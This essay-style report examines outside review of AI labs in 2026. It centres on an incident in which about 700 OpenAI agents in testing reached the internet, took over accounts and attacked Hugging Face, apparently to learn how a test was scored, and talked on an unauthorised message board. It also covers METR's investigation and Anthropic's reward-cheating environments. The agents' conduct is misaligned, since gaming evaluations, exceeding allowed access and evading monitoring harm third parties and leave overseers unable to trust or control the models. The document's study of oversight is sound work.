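OpenAI's managers did not lack warnings before the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, provide most of this timeline:

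| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices that models in testing are reaching the open internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4 to 6 July | Agents cause an outage in an internal system; OpenAI investigates, makes repairs and believes it has fixed the problem |
| 11 to 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
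| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 to 20 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |

OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

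Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the newspaper, which saw the messages, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures.

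If this account is right, the case looks a lot like Silicon Valley Bank, where managers knew about serious weaknesses and chose not to fix them. Another reader of the files would have helped only if that person could insist on an answer. On 27 June, by contrast, on-call staff saw one alert and judged it not serious enough to stop a test, and executives may never have heard about it. An inspector who also knew about the May escapes might have connected them to the alert, but an internal safety team with enough time to look might have done so too.

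### Six days on OpenAI's premises

Two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee spent six days on site at OpenAI, over three visits, to investigate how the company's agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail what they could see.

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When they asked for more, OpenAI provided about 200 others and a complete copy of the main message board that the agents had used to communicate without permission. On 3 August, the investigators asked for a broader set of data to check whether they had seen everything relevant, but said they could go ahead without it. OpenAI decided against providing it because of the time it would take.

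During their second visit, the investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages related to the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them many more transcripts, for a total of about 1,300. This time they could trace 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

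This is good evidence that outsiders can improve the record of an incident. OpenAI had declined to assemble the broader data in early August, but offered a more complete set on 12 August, after the investigators reported that they were missing most of the activity. OpenAI was still investigating, though, and might have collected the other transcripts anyway. The investigators' test was simple enough for any inspector to copy. Like the engineers who re-measured pollution in Gujarat, they checked a random sample instead of trusting the selection they had received.

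It is less clear what OpenAI's managers learned. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts METR's count of about 700 attacking agents with the public's earlier belief that there had been one or two, but OpenAI may already have known there were more. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says that the outside assessment informed its own analysis, which is too vague to show what managers learned from it.

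METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test was scored. Many people had assumed the attack was meant to steal the answers, but the agents already had a way to produce them. The private report to OpenAI's staff contained over 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, while OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published one.

The investigators could not read everything, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying but couldn't rule it out. A regulator would face the same choice between reading a small part of the file and trusting an AI system to summarise the rest. If it uses an AI system, the regulator should at least choose a model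 from a different developer.

### What the investigators could not ask

OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May escapes and everything after the attack. The alert of 27 June fell within that period, but the seven agreed questions covered the models, their instructions and their behaviour, not how OpenAI's staff responded. The terms also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

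These limits make it impossible to credit the investigators with the changes OpenAI made afterwards. OpenAI says it now isolates its test systems better and monitors its agents' reasoning and actions more closely. Any company would presumably have made similar changes after such a public failure, and METR had no mandate to judge whether the changes were adequate.

Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher without any special access, found some of the activity that the dates excluded. Reuters reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, published in The Straits Times, that Wiedermann-Moeller had found evidence that OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the company's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought it went beyond what OpenAI had described in August, although they saw no sign of a breach.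 OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the newly discovered activity.

Wiedermann-Moeller had far fewer records than METR but could choose where to look. An inspector needs both extensive records and that freedom. Even with access to 1,300 transcripts, an inspector may not be able to learn what the company knew in May if the agreement covers only the period from 26 June.

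Future investigators may also find it harder to get candid answers. METR's team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and praised their openness, but OpenAI has since dismissed two employees involved in the investigation. The reasons for the dismissals are disputed.

### The pilot at four companies

In its four-company pilot, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR tested the companies' internal models and reviewed non-public evidence about how each company controlled its AI agents. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's explanation that it wrote a private report for each company, and that the company could then approve the non-public evidence METR wanted to publish. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the public report indicated otherwise.

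Separating the private reports from the public one is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot read the documents most likely to have influenced managers. If METR repeated the exercise, it could ask each company beforehand to predict its private report's findings. Publishing only the number of correct predictions would show how much the managers had to learn while revealing very little confidential information.

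The pilot did not prevent the summer's incidents at Anthropic or OpenAI. It should not be judged a failure for that, because METR was examining agents that the companies used for their own work, and the incidents happened in tests. A review can make a company pay attention to the area under review without making it check others. Anthropic later said that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, in its efforts to contain and monitor its models.

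### Would the companies have changed anyway?

In its March review, METR doubted that Anthropic's training avoided encouraging bad behaviour. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. METR's review may not have prompted the freeze, because Anthropic gives other reasons for it. Its staff were creating environments faster than they could check them, and some training had accidentally used the models' written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

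Anthropic also undid three days of training in February after noticing signs of cheating, before METR published either of its 2026 reviews. So the company sometimes acts on its own records without an outsider's help. Measuring what reviewers add would require knowing how often it does so when it expects no outside review, and there is no comparison group for that.

The timing makes it even harder to tell what effect the reviewers had. Within a few weeks of the attack, OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny, Anthropic had found its own incidents, and the EU's AI Office had gained the power to demand documents. Any of these could have made managers more careful. Although the reviewers had no enforcement powers, the cases are not a clean test of access without enforcement, because the companies had other reasons to fear the consequences of a bad answer.

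The published cases may not be typical either. METR wants companies to keep inviting it, and a company gains some credit for opening its files, so both benefit from accounts in which the review went well. Private reports could also have led to improvements that neither side has mentioned, so it is hard to say whether the published cases overstate or understate what outside reviewers changed.

The reviewers mostly improved the record of things that had already happened, and no published account describes a reviewer's finding that delayed a release. The most drastic decisions came before the reviewers' findings. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its own search found the first suspicious transcripts, and it had tightened its rules for outside testers by the end of August. OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the attack nine days before it agreed terms with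 METR.

A regulator might review OpenAI more effectively than METR could, because it could choose its own dates, ask who decided to ignore an alert, and return to check the repairs. But OpenAI's researchers might not have spoken as freely to someone who could fine the company, and its lawyers would certainly have wanted to attend.
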